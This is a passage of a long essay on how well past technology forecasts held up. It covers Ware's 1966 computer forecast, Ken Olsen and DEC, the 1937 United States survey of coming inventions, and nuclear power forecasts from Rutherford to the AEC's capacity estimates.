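Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, applied the same kind of reasoning to whole computers. He presented his forecast to RAND's trustees and an Air Force advisory group in November 1965, and RAND issued it the next year. *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact* (Ware, 1966) compared RAND's JOHNNIAC, a 1953 computer that weighed about 5,000 pounds and filled 300 to 400 cubic feet, with a new machine that weighed 50 pounds, filled a third of a cubic foot, and was about ten times as fast. The 1.5-ton computer that Popular Mechanics had imagined in 1949 would have weighed sixty times as much as the new machine.

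Ware then used trend charts by a RAND colleague, Paul Armer, to look ten years ahead. The last column below is a rough comparison with machines that people could buy in the mid-1970s.

| | 1955 to 1965 | Forecast for 1965 to 1975 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of processor and memory | 10 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller | About right for the smallest machines |
| Speed | 200 times faster | 200 times faster | About 30 times faster |
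| Cost per operation | 300 times cheaper | 300 times cheaper | About 70 times cheaper |

Shrunk by the full factor of 10,000, JOHNNIAC would take up about 60 cubic inches. In 1975 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began selling the LSI-11, a processor and a small memory on one circuit board of about 8.5 by 10 inches. Without its case and power supply, it took up less than 60 cubic inches. However, the result depends on which computer is used as the starting point. A machine one-thousandth the size of Ware's 50-pound computer would have fitted inside a matchbox, and nobody in 1975 could build one that small with a comparable memory.

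Ware expected computers to reach about a billion operations a second by the mid-1970s. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, could reach about 160 million and weighed more than five tons. Supercomputers passed a billion in the mid-1980s, about ten years later than Ware expected.

The cost estimate compares two small machines. DEC's PDP-8 of 1965 cost $18,000, according to the 1988 *Ken Olsen Interview* with the company's founder, and did about 333,000 additions a second. The Altair 8800, a 1975 kit for hobbyists, cost about $400 and did about 500,000 additions a second. An addition was therefore nearly 70 times cheaper on the Altair, or a little over 100 times after inflation. Even this comparison favours Ware, since the Altair added smaller numbers and came with almost no memory.

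Ware was too cautious about the chips themselves. He expected 200,000 circuit elements per square inch by the early 1970s, up from about 3,000, while Moore's figures imply that the densest chip of 1975 had several times as many. A computer also needs a case, a power supply, and equipment for getting data in and out, and these did not get cheaper nearly as fast as chips did. He also thought magnetic cores, tiny rings threaded on wires, might well remain the main form of memory, but memory chips replaced them during the 1970s.

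None of this undermines his main conclusion, that from the early 1970s computers would be "small, powerful, plentiful, and inexpensive". A manager who believed Ware would have been much better prepared than one who believed Drucker. But Ware, like Moore, hedged on whether people would have a console connected to a large central computer or a small machine of their own, and he did not say which was more likely. He thought most homes would have one or the other by the mid-1980s, as another household appliance.

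### Weather by appointment

In the same paper, Ware suggested that by the mid-1980s people would know how to control the weather, though they might lack the energy to do it. If they managed it, a "Weather Central" would arrange the storms and publish an annual schedule of rain and snow, and the deserts of Nevada and California might feed the United States. He also thought that laboratories might fall out of use as scientists turned to computer models, and that doctors might learn to grow new organs.

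Ware described these as suggestions about what computers could make possible, not as predictions. Several of his other suggestions were good. He expected that engineers would design on screen, that homes would receive voice, video and data digitally over one broadband cable, and that government files would make intensive surveillance of individuals possible.

The weather suggestion had much weaker support than the hardware forecast. Ware could measure how fast computers were improving, but he had no similar record of people controlling storms, so he had to assume that enough computing would produce enough understanding. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had already given reason to doubt that in 1963, when he showed, in a simple model of a moving fluid, that tiny differences at the start can soon lead to completely different outcomes. This limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather,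 whatever computer they use. Faster computers did make weather forecasts much better, but no country controls when storms happen.

### The microprocessor

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, put a complete processor on one chip with about 2,300 transistors, well below the number Moore's line projected for that year. The chip undermined the economic case for sharing a large computer.

Under Grosch's law, bigger machines gave buyers cheaper computing, but microprocessors made computing cheaper through mass production. A chip is expensive to design but cheap to copy, so a company that sells a million small processors can charge very little for each. The maker of a large computer had to recover its design costs from far fewer customers. Small processors also became faster with each generation of chips, until a large machine built from special circuits was an expensive way to buy computing.

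In 1972 Gordon Bell, a leading designer of DEC's computers, told an audience at MIT that each decade would bring a new and cheaper class of computer, and that chip companies would eventually become computer makers. In the same talk, which he recounts in a chapter of Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, he wrongly predicted that chips would improve for six more years and then level off. He later explained that engineers work on three-year product cycles and can seldom see more than two cycles ahead. Bell was also too optimistic in 1960, when he expected computers to recognise speech by 1980. He later judged that it took twice as long.

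In *A Congeries on the Computer-in-the-home Market*, a memo to DEC's Operations Committee, Bell (1969) also called the home computer inevitable and urged the company to start early. He wrote that everyone said people wanted large central machines, and that he disagreed. He listed dozens of uses, including teaching children, calculating taxes, playing games, writing letters and shopping from home. He wanted programs distributed on cassettes through something like a record club. At the end he asked the committee to tick one of four boxes: now, soon, later or never.

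### What Ken Olsen meant

DEC is now better known for the opposite opinion. Its founder and president, Ken Olsen, supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that "there is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home".

The evidence for the sentence is second-hand. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced it to a 1984 book of mistaken predictions, whose compilers got it from David Ahl, a former DEC employee, in 1982. In 2017, O'Toole reported that other researchers had found further citations, including one from July 1982 and some in *Creative Computing*, the magazine Ahl had founded. Ahl had reason to remember such a remark. According to Freiberger and Swaine's *Fire in the Valley*, he once presented DEC's Operations Committee with a plan to sell a personal computer, and the plan died after Olsen replied that he could see no reason why anyone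 would want a home computer. This story also comes from Ahl's recollection, so it doesn't independently confirm the quotation.

Olsen later said he had been objecting to a computer that would run the whole house, down to recording what people took from the refrigerator. He pointed out that his family had used computers at home almost from the start. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this and classifies the popular version as a legend. Snopes may be right, but it relies heavily on what Olsen said decades later, when he had good reason to prefer the kinder interpretation. Bell, who worked for him, treats the remark as a real prediction that home computers would have no market. However, Bell also repeats the Watson quotation about five computers as fact, so he may have picked up the familiar version of Olsen's remark too.

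Olsen's 1988 interview is better evidence of his views, because it is in his own words. He said that DEC had seen in the early 1970s that small computers would become easy to make, and had formally decided to leave them to others because "anybody could build them". DEC would instead do the harder work of connecting computers into networks. He still believed that most people in an organisation wanted a terminal, so that they wouldn't have to look after disks and data. He also called it nonsense that networked small machines would replace big ones, since no company would keep vital records on somebody's desk.

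So Olsen did foresee cheap small computers. He misjudged how many people would want one and how much money there was in selling them. His existing business made that mistake easy. In a history for its twentieth anniversary in 1977, Digital Equipment Corporation reported more than 90,000 systems in operation and sales of a billion dollars a year. It had grown by selling computers that were much smaller than IBM's and were shared within a laboratory or department, and it kept improving those machines. The PC maker Compaq bought DEC in 1998.

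Even Moore, who had forecast the component very accurately and ran the company that made it, could not see what people would do with it. He told Engineer Live that he forgot about his 1965 forecast of home computers. When an Intel engineer proposed building one, the only use anyone could think of was storing recipes, and Intel did not pursue it.

### The largest machines grew too

The largest computers kept growing even as components and the computers most people own shrank, so the usual moral of this history, that experts expected big computers and the future turned out to be small, is only partly true. Jaguar, the world's fastest computer around 2010, weighed almost 200 tons and drew 10 megawatts, according to TechRadar. That is about fifty times as much power as ENIAC drew.

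AI data centres are far larger than ENIAC. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with about 946. About one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the two is uncertain. Either could draw about 5,000 times as much power as ENIAC. New Carlisle would need about a third of the power of Niagara Falls, which was McCulloch's example of an absurd power requirement. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It also estimates that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

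Miniaturisation caused much of this growth. Cheap chips made it possible to put a computer on every desk, and also to put hundreds of thousands of processors in one place. Moore's line could show how cheap a component would become, but not how many components people would want to connect, which depends on the work. A letter or a tax return needs very little computing, so people had no reason to share a computer once a small machine could do the job. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of chips working together, and the company that trained it can then serve it to millions of people from the same sites. Olsen's argument about vital records also held up fairly well, since most companies now keep theirs on central machines.

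Even so, Greenberger and Drucker were wrong about more than timing. Today's data centres do not depend on Grosch's law, and nearly everyone who uses an AI service reaches it through a phone or laptop that is faster than a Cray-1, not through a bare terminal. The timing error also mattered by itself. Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006, so a company that had taken Drucker's advice in 1967 and waited for the utility would have waited 39 years, through the whole rise of the personal computer.

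## The 1937 United States survey of coming inventions

Drucker, Ware and Moore disagreed about the future of computers, but computers already existed when they made their forecasts. *Technological Trends and National Policy* (National Resources Committee, 1937) came out eight years before ENIAC. The committee, a planning body in Franklin Roosevelt's government, first had to decide which inventions mattered. Its report ran to 450,000 words, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*, and Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise down the Potomac.

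William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the survey. His colleague S. Colum Gilfillan, who also studied how inventions come about, wrote about predicting them. Other contributors covered unemployment and people's resistance to new techniques.

Ogburn believed that laws, towns and habits adapt to new machines only after a delay, which he called cultural lag. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, explains that Ogburn wanted to forecast the social effects of inventions more than the inventions themselves, so that governments could shorten the delay. Ogburn complained in 1937 that highways were too narrow because nobody had foreseen the car. The committee wanted a permanent board to watch for similar cases. Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, call the report the first modern technology assessment, a study of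 a technology's consequences that helps a government decide what to do about it.

### Why Ogburn and Gilfillan thought inventions were predictable

In 1922 Ogburn had published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz worked out. He concluded that inventions depend mainly on what a society already knows and needs. If Newton had died young, someone else would have found calculus. An invention that does not depend on one genius should be easier to predict.

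The second argument was that inventions take decades to become important. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper feature about the report, gives figures for nineteen inventions voted the most useful of those introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use 12 more, for a total of 50. Elsewhere Ogburn put the delay at about a quarter of a century, perhaps because he was counting from a later stage. Either figure would imply that most of the inventions that would matter in 1960 already existed in 1937, so a planner could look for them.

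Gilfillan was the more confident of the two. Godin quotes him as saying that prediction could be done "with high average of success". He argued that a great invention is an accumulation of many small ones, which forms a trend that forecasters can extend. He also noted that different devices can often serve the same purpose, so a forecaster in 1937 could expect pilots to find their way through fog even if it was unclear which of several possible instruments would guide them. Gilfillan had more trust in a conclusion when several independent trends supported it, and he advised forecasters to say they were in doubt when the trends conflicted.

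The list of duplicates supports only a weaker claim, that many inventions were ripe by the time people made them. A forecaster has to recognise ripeness in advance, without the hindsight Ogburn had. The figures on delay also rely on hindsight, because they come from inventions that had already succeeded. And an average delay of 50 years leaves room for some inventions that take only ten, which are the ones a planner has most reason to fear.

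Ogburn admitted that most inventions fail and that it is hard to tell which will sell, since that depends on cost, substitutes, regulation and public opinion. He still thought it possible to pick out the most influential inventions from the vast number that existed.

### The thirteen inventions

The committee picked thirteen inventions that might soon come into wide use and change society. The list below follows Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937), except that it replaces the magazine's "synthetic fiber" with "synthetic rubber", which appears in the newspaper feature and is almost certainly correct.

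| Invention | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton picker | Machines picked under a tenth of the American crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970 |
| Air conditioning | About one American home in eight had it in 1960, and more than half by 1980 |
| Plastics | World output grew from about 2 million tonnes in 1950 to over 400 million today |
| Photoelectric cell ("electric eye") | Became a routine part of doors, alarms, sorting machines and scanners |
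| Cotton-like and wool-like fibres from cellulose | Sold well, but nylon and polyester, which are not made from cellulose, became more important |
| Synthetic rubber | American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to over 700,000 in 1944 |
| Prefabricated houses | Builders still put up most American houses on site |
| Television | 9% of American households had a set in 1950 and 87% in 1960 |
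| Facsimile transmission | Newspapers by radio failed; offices adopted the fax machine in the 1980s |
| Automobile trailers | Roughly one American home in twenty is now a mobile home |
| Gasoline from coal | Germany relied on it in the war and South Africa later; the United States never used much |
| Steep-flight aircraft (autogyros and helicopters) | Helicopters became important to armies and rescue services; autogyros stayed rare |
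| Tray agriculture (crops grown in nutrient solution) | Common for greenhouse vegetables, negligible for the main field crops |

Six of the thirteen became about as important as the committee could have hoped: the cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and television. Prefabricated houses, coal gasoline and tray agriculture stayed marginal in the United States. The other four caught on in a different form or for a different use. Another judge might classify two or three of the thirteen differently, because the committee never said how much use would count as wide.

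That is a respectable result by the standards of the time. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in a field predicted no better than anyone else. These findings are hard to reconcile with Gilfillan's high average of success. The committee had an easier task than many of Wise's forecasters, since all thirteen inventions already existed in some form. For example, the brothers John and Mack Rust had shown their cotton picker in Mississippi in 1936, and the BBC had begun regular television broadcasts the same year.

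Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself, though Ogburn most wanted to know the effects. In its boldest forecast of this sort, the committee warned that the mechanical cotton picker might have catastrophic effects on Black Southerners, and asked whether the South's surplus workers would flood the cities of the North and West. Several million Black Southerners moved there between 1940 and 1970. But about a million and a half of them left during the 1940s, when people still picked nearly all the cotton by hand and war factories were hiring. The machine can explain only part of the migration, though the committee was right to tell planners to expect one.

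Other statements about effects were too weak to test. For example, according to the newspaper feature, air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation.

The forecast for facsimile was wrong about how people would use the technology. A machine in the home was supposed to print a newspaper sent by radio overnight. By 1947 Ogburn himself had doubts, and Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reproduces the passage in which he explained them. A paper printed at a central press and delivered by mail or messenger was a cheap substitute. Farmers, who waited longest for their papers, might want the machine, but many had no electricity to run it.

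### What the committee left out

The best-known criticism of the report is about what it left out. In *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (1993), Charles Townes, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser, gave the committee credit for plant breeding, more efficient electrical machinery and synthetic rubber. But he said it had "missed all the important new and most exciting things", and listed antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, computers, the laser and genetic engineering.

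Townes was summarizing a huge document in a public lecture, so he may have missed a passing mention of one of these. Genetic engineering does not belong on the list, because he took the committee's horizon to be 25 years and biologists first spliced genes in the early 1970s. The rest arrived within the 25 years. How much each omission counts against the committee depends on what anyone could have known in July 1937.

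**Antibiotics.** Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in a medical journal in 1929. Few people saw it as a potential medicine, because it was unstable and chemists who tried to purify it in the early 1930s gave up. In 1940, somewhat later than Townes remembered, Howard Florey's team at Oxford first showed that it could cure infected mice. A careful reader in 1937 could have listed penicillin as a possibility but had no good reason to rank it above hundreds of others. None of the thirteen inventions is a medicine, although there was better reason to expect antibacterial drugs in general. The first sulfa drug, a synthetic chemical, had reached the market in 1935, and American newspapers reported in December 1936 that it had saved the president's son from a throat infection.

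**Jet engines.** Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, had patented a jet engine in 1930, and the patent was public. He first ran an engine in April 1937, three months before the report appeared, and Hans von Ohain ran one in Germany the same year, but few people outside their workshops knew. American engineers had a reason to ignore the idea. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham, a government physicist, had calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles an hour, though he noted that the disadvantage shrank as speed rose. Like McCulloch's estimate for vacuum tubes, his calculation was sound under its assumptions, but aircraft later became much faster.

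When Townes was a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two of his friends were working on rockets there. They were told not to talk about the work because their sponsor, the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán, thought science fiction had so discredited rockets that Caltech would be embarrassed if the public found out. A committee that asked respectable engineers about promising work would have had trouble learning about it.

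Radar was one of the most important inventions the survey omitted. Several governments already had it and kept it secret, including the United States government, which published the survey. In Britain, Robert Watson-Watt had shown in 1935 that radio echoes could reveal an aircraft, and by 1937 the country was building a chain of radar stations. The United States Navy's laboratory had tracked aircraft with radio pulses in 1936, and the Army demonstrated a set to the Secretary of War in May 1937.

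**Electronic computers.** Nobody had built an electronic computer, but its main component, the electron tube, was on sale. The newspaper feature reports general agreement that the tube was the greatest invention of the century, and that the electric eye might be used "to perform mathematical calculations". The committee therefore connected electronics with calculation, but only as one of many uses for the electric eye, along with opening doors. Soon afterwards, in November 1937, George Stibitz, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wired together telephone relays that could add binary numbers. Townes, who later worked there, remembered him wheeling a rack of relays from laboratory to laboratory to show that machines should calculate with digits, while most people laughed. Moore forecast a component well but could not say what people would do with it, and the committee had the same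 trouble with the electron tube.

**Nuclear energy.** In July 1937 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch published their explanation in February 1939, according to a history from the National Academies. The committee could have speculated about atomic energy, as novelists did, but it could not have found fission by searching laboratories or patents.

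The transistor (1947) and the laser (1960) were likewise years from discovery. But penicillin, the jet engine, the rocket and radar all existed, so Ogburn's premise that most of the next generation's important inventions had already been made was roughly half right even for those his committee missed. He was wrong to think he could pick them out. The American patent office alone granted nearly 38,000 patents in 1937, and neither penicillin nor radar would have stood out among them.

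### Why the delays shrank

The committee also overestimated how long these inventions would take to become important. Ogburn's average delay was 50 years, but radar was defending Britain five years after Watson-Watt's first trial. Jet fighters were in combat seven years after Whittle first ran his engine in 1937, while a 50-year delay would have made jets important in about 1987. Atomic bombs exploded less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

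Gilfillan later supplied much of the explanation in *Invention and the Patent System* (1964), arguing that fundamental civilian inventions take so long because nobody pays for their early development. A patent lasted 17 years and usually expired before the invention earned much. His examples were television, the helicopter, jet propulsion, the prefabricated house and the newspaper printed at home by radio. All but jet propulsion were among the 1937 survey's thirteen inventions or their uses. Military inventions were mostly an exception, because governments paid for them. If he was right, the 50-year delay came from inventors' lack of money, and it would shrink sharply whenever somebody decided to spend enough.

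The war led to that decision for nearly everything the committee had missed. *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952), a history of American life since 1900, judged that the country's technology advanced at least as much between 1935 and 1950 as it had with Henry Ford's assembly line. Many economists in the late 1930s had thought the American economy was mature. The war also helped some of the inventions the committee had picked. Japan's conquest of the rubber plantations of South-East Asia did more to advance synthetic rubber than any trend visible in 1937.

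### The best defence of the report

Townes partly defended the committee himself. He called it thoughtful and intelligent, and said that few people at the time would have seen things differently or written a better report. He thought committees were conservative and unlikely to predict anything surprising. This fully excuses the committee for missing fission, the transistor and the laser. It almost fully excuses it for missing radar, since the Army and Navy could hardly be expected to share a military secret with people writing a public report.

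A second defence is that Ogburn mainly wanted mayors, employers and legislators to prepare for machines that were about to spread, and a list of inventions close to the market suited that purpose. A southern governor who took the warning about cotton seriously in 1937 would have had more than ten years to act before the machines arrived in large numbers. The report looks poor if it is judged as a plan for the country's research over the next 25 years, which is how Townes described it, because it leaves out antibiotics and jets.

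It is a weaker defence of Gilfillan's general claim. By his own principle, the committee could have forecast purposes without naming devices, and some of those purposes were clear in 1937. Doctors wanted drugs that killed bacteria and air forces wanted warning of bombers, so the committee could have expected large efforts to develop both without having heard of penicillin or radar.

Townes's example of good planning did not depend on forecasting a particular device. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell, noticed that physicists were beginning to understand solids, which his company's equipment used widely, so he hired some of those physicists. One of them, William Shockley, tried early in the war to make an amplifier out of a solid and failed. The transistor came a few years later, when Walter Brattain noticed something odd while measuring the surface of a solid and John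 Bardeen recognised it as amplification. Townes, who worked at Bell, did not believe later claims that Kelly had foreseen it.

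## Nuclear energy: dismissed in 1933, overestimated by 1974

The 1937 committee could not have known about fission, but physicists had speculated about energy from atoms for a generation. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1904 prediction that anyone who could control the rate at which radioactive elements break down would get enormous energy from a tiny amount of matter. In 1933 he dismissed the idea of atomic power. By 1974 government experts expected about ten times as much of it as the world went on to build.

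### What Rutherford ruled out

Rutherford, then the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. In the version that Today in Science History reproduces, he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing" and said that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine". In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported that experiments had completely disproved the hope of such a power source.

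The experiments had shown only that one way of splitting atoms used more energy than it released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory, fired protons at lithium. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), roughly 70 times the 250,000 it arrives with. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and nearly all the protons lost their energy in the target without splitting anything. At 250,000 volts only about one in a billion split a nucleus, so the experimenters put in about fifteen million times as much energy as they got out.

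The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls the remark perfectly reasonable as a judgment on that method. It also cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford took nuclear energy more seriously than his words suggest. Rutherford had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

### The chain reaction

Rutherford knew of no way for one reaction to set off the next. Part of the answer was already available, because his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it.

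Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later recalled that it annoyed him and that the solution came to him as he crossed a street. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first neutron would produce two, those would produce four, and so on. The eightieth doubling alone would involve about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains, and the experimenter would have had to supply only the first neutron.

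Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and the ones he tried did not. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to give the patent up. That same week Hahn and Strassmann submitted their evidence that uranium splits. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

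Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome first bombarded it with neutrons, but they did not realize it. According to a Royal Society lecture on Rutherford's last years, they still thought in 1937 that the uranium was turning into heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that it might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up.

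A uranium nucleus that splits releases about 200 million electronvolts and two or three neutrons. Some neutrons escape, and other material absorbs some. The reaction dies out if the neutrons from each split cause, on average, fewer than one further split, and it runs steadily if they cause exactly one. Fermi's team pushed that average just above one in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech in Leicester. They did it by stacking uranium among blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium.

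Rutherford's arithmetic was right for the method he had in mind. He would have been right to say that nobody knew a way to get useful energy from the atom, and that would have stayed true for five more years. But he went further, although his own laboratory had discovered the neutron the year before.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known overestimate came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He predicted in the same passage that famine would end and people would live much longer.

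Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and which the AEC was then studying in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined this claim in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found little to support it. Nothing in Strauss's papers suggests that he meant fusion, and his staff's suggestions for the speech were about fission. A few days later, when reporters asked him on the radio about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the prediction and said it might come true soon. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that its results were a long way off.

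Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry disowned the phrase. The president of a Cleveland electricity company called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. That objection also applies to fusion. Gielecki and Hewlett estimate that 60 to 70% of the cost of generating nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, which somebody has to pay for even if the fuel is free. At best, customers might have paid a flat monthly charge. Strauss may have meant no more than that, since he compared electricity with water, which many American homes then received without a meter.

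### The forecasts for 1980 and 2000

Hardly anyone in the industry believed Strauss, so his phrase is poor evidence of expert opinion. The AEC's forecasts of capacity, the most power that plants can produce at one time, are much better evidence. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* collects the American forecasts for 1980 and the AEC's 1974 forecast for 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett give the 1972 forecast. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that the AEC's successor cut the lower figure in 1975. The GAO recorded what the government expected in early 1979.

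| Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast for the United States (gigawatts) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | about 52 |
| 1964 | 1980 | 75 | about 52 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 145 | about 52 |
| 1971 | 1980 | 151 | about 52 |
| 1974 | 1980 | 102 | about 52 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825 to 1,500 | about 98 |
| 1974 | 2000 | 850 to 1,400 | about 98 |
| 1975 | 2000 | at least 625 | about 98 |
| Early 1979 | 2000 | 340 | about 98 |

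The earliest forecast for 1980, made in 1962, was the most accurate. Forecasters in 1971 had nine more years of experience and only half as far to look ahead, but their error was about eight times as large. Between the two forecasts, American utilities had ordered an average of 23 reactors a year, and the 1971 forecasters assumed that the boom would continue.

Very simple baselines would have beaten the Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 forecast for 2000. The AEC's count for March 1974 was 26 gigawatts licensed to operate, 52 under construction and another 119 on order. A forecast of no change would have missed by 72 gigawatts, while the AEC's lower figure missed by more than 750. A forecast that utilities would finish the plants under construction and then stop would have been 78 gigawatts, which misses by 20. Even if utilities had completed every reactor on the list, the country would have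 had less than a quarter of the AEC's lower figure.

Goodman and Krymm, writing for the International Atomic Energy Agency, expected the world to have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. To reach that, the world would have had to finish about 140 large reactors a year for 25 years. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 gigawatts, a tenth of the forecast.

### The European forecast

Muehlhauser's list of checkable forecasts includes a 1967 forecast that "installed power" in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The forecaster must have meant nuclear power. A bulletin from Euratom (1967), the Community's atomic energy organisation, shows that member countries planned about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity for 1970, whereas Italy alone expected at least 28,000 megawatts from all energy sources by 1975.

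In 2000 the six countries that formed the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity: 63,000 in France, 21,000 in Germany, nearly 6,000 in Belgium and a few hundred in the Netherlands. Italy had closed its reactors and Luxembourg never had any. The forecast was about four times too high. Including the countries that had joined by 2000, the total was still only a little over 120,000.

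In the same bulletin, Hans Michaelis, Euratom's director for economics, explained why he was optimistic. A new nuclear plant would cost about $150 per kilowatt of capacity, and its owner would pay 10% of that each year in capital charges. Spread over 7,000 hours of operation, this comes to 0.21 cents per kilowatt-hour, out of a total cost of 0.45 cents. A conventional plant could match that only if its coal cost $9 a tonne, and Michaelis expected imported fuel to stay above $10.

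That left a thin margin, which depended on the price of the plant. If construction had cost twice as much and the yearly charge had been 15%, the total would have risen to about 0.88 cents. American reactor sales had encouraged Michaelis, but those prices were a poor guide to costs. Gielecki and Hewlett report that Westinghouse and General Electric sold several early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs.

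### Demand for electricity

The largest error was probably in forecasting demand. American electricity use grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993, according to Gielecki and Hewlett. Higher oil prices encouraged people to save energy, and the economy moved away from heavy industry. Goodman and Krymm recalled that before the oil crisis, forecasters firmly believed growth of 7 to 8% would last for the rest of the century.

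Demand would have multiplied by 6.6 between 1974 and 2000 if it had grown at 7.5% a year, but by only 2.1 at 2.9%. New power stations have to meet the increase, which is 5.6 times the 1974 level in the first case and 1.1 times in the second. Leaving aside the replacement of old plants, the country therefore needed only about a fifth of the new capacity that forecasters expected. If nuclear power had kept its expected share of that smaller total, the AEC's range of 850 to 1,400 gigawatts would have shrunk to about 170 to 280.

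Other energy forecasters made the same mistake. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* describes a review of forecasts of American energy use in which only one forecast came close. The people who made that forecast were trying to show that renewable sources could power the country, not to predict what would happen.

Goodman and Krymm expected the oil crisis to help the nuclear industry. They calculated that a reactor saved $70 a year per kilowatt in fuel compared with an oil-fired plant, enough to repay its extra construction cost within four years. They also named most of the problems that later arose: regulation, public opposition, delays and the difficulty of raising money when interest rates were high. But they could not quantify several of these problems, and their main estimate still had nuclear plants making up nearly 40% of the world's generating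 capacity.

### Construction costs and delays

Even after accounting for slower growth in demand, the AEC expected roughly two or three times as much nuclear capacity as utilities built. Rising costs are the obvious explanation. Gielecki and Hewlett give overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 75 American plants in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Final cost |
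|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1967 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970 to 1971 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1974 to 1975 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976 to 1977 | 794 | 2,132 |

Utilities kept raising their cost estimates, but the estimates were still too low. Even when a plant was 90% complete, they underestimated its final cost by about 14% on average. The think tank IFP cites later data in which costs rose ninefold in about ten years, compared with 3.4-fold in the data the government compiled in 1986. The difference is probably because several of the most expensive plants were unfinished in 1986.

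Forecasters had expected nuclear plants to get cheaper as manufacturers gained experience, as most products do. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues checked whether costs had fallen within individual designs, which an average across many reactor types might not show. They looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities built in quantity, and costs rose for all four. For three of them, the first plant was the cheapest.

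Delays made plants more expensive because interest built up during construction. Suppose a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt before interest, and the owner borrows the money in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. After five years at 5% interest, the owner owes about $1,105 per kilowatt. After twelve years at 12%, the debt is about $2,010. The owner also can't sell electricity from the plant until it is finished, and by then a utility that ordered it to meet 7% annual growth in demand may not need it. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled.

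### Regulation and accidents

Many people blame regulators for the rise in costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) cites a finding that most of the increase in those years came from accountability requirements, including regulatory reviews, inspection and testing.

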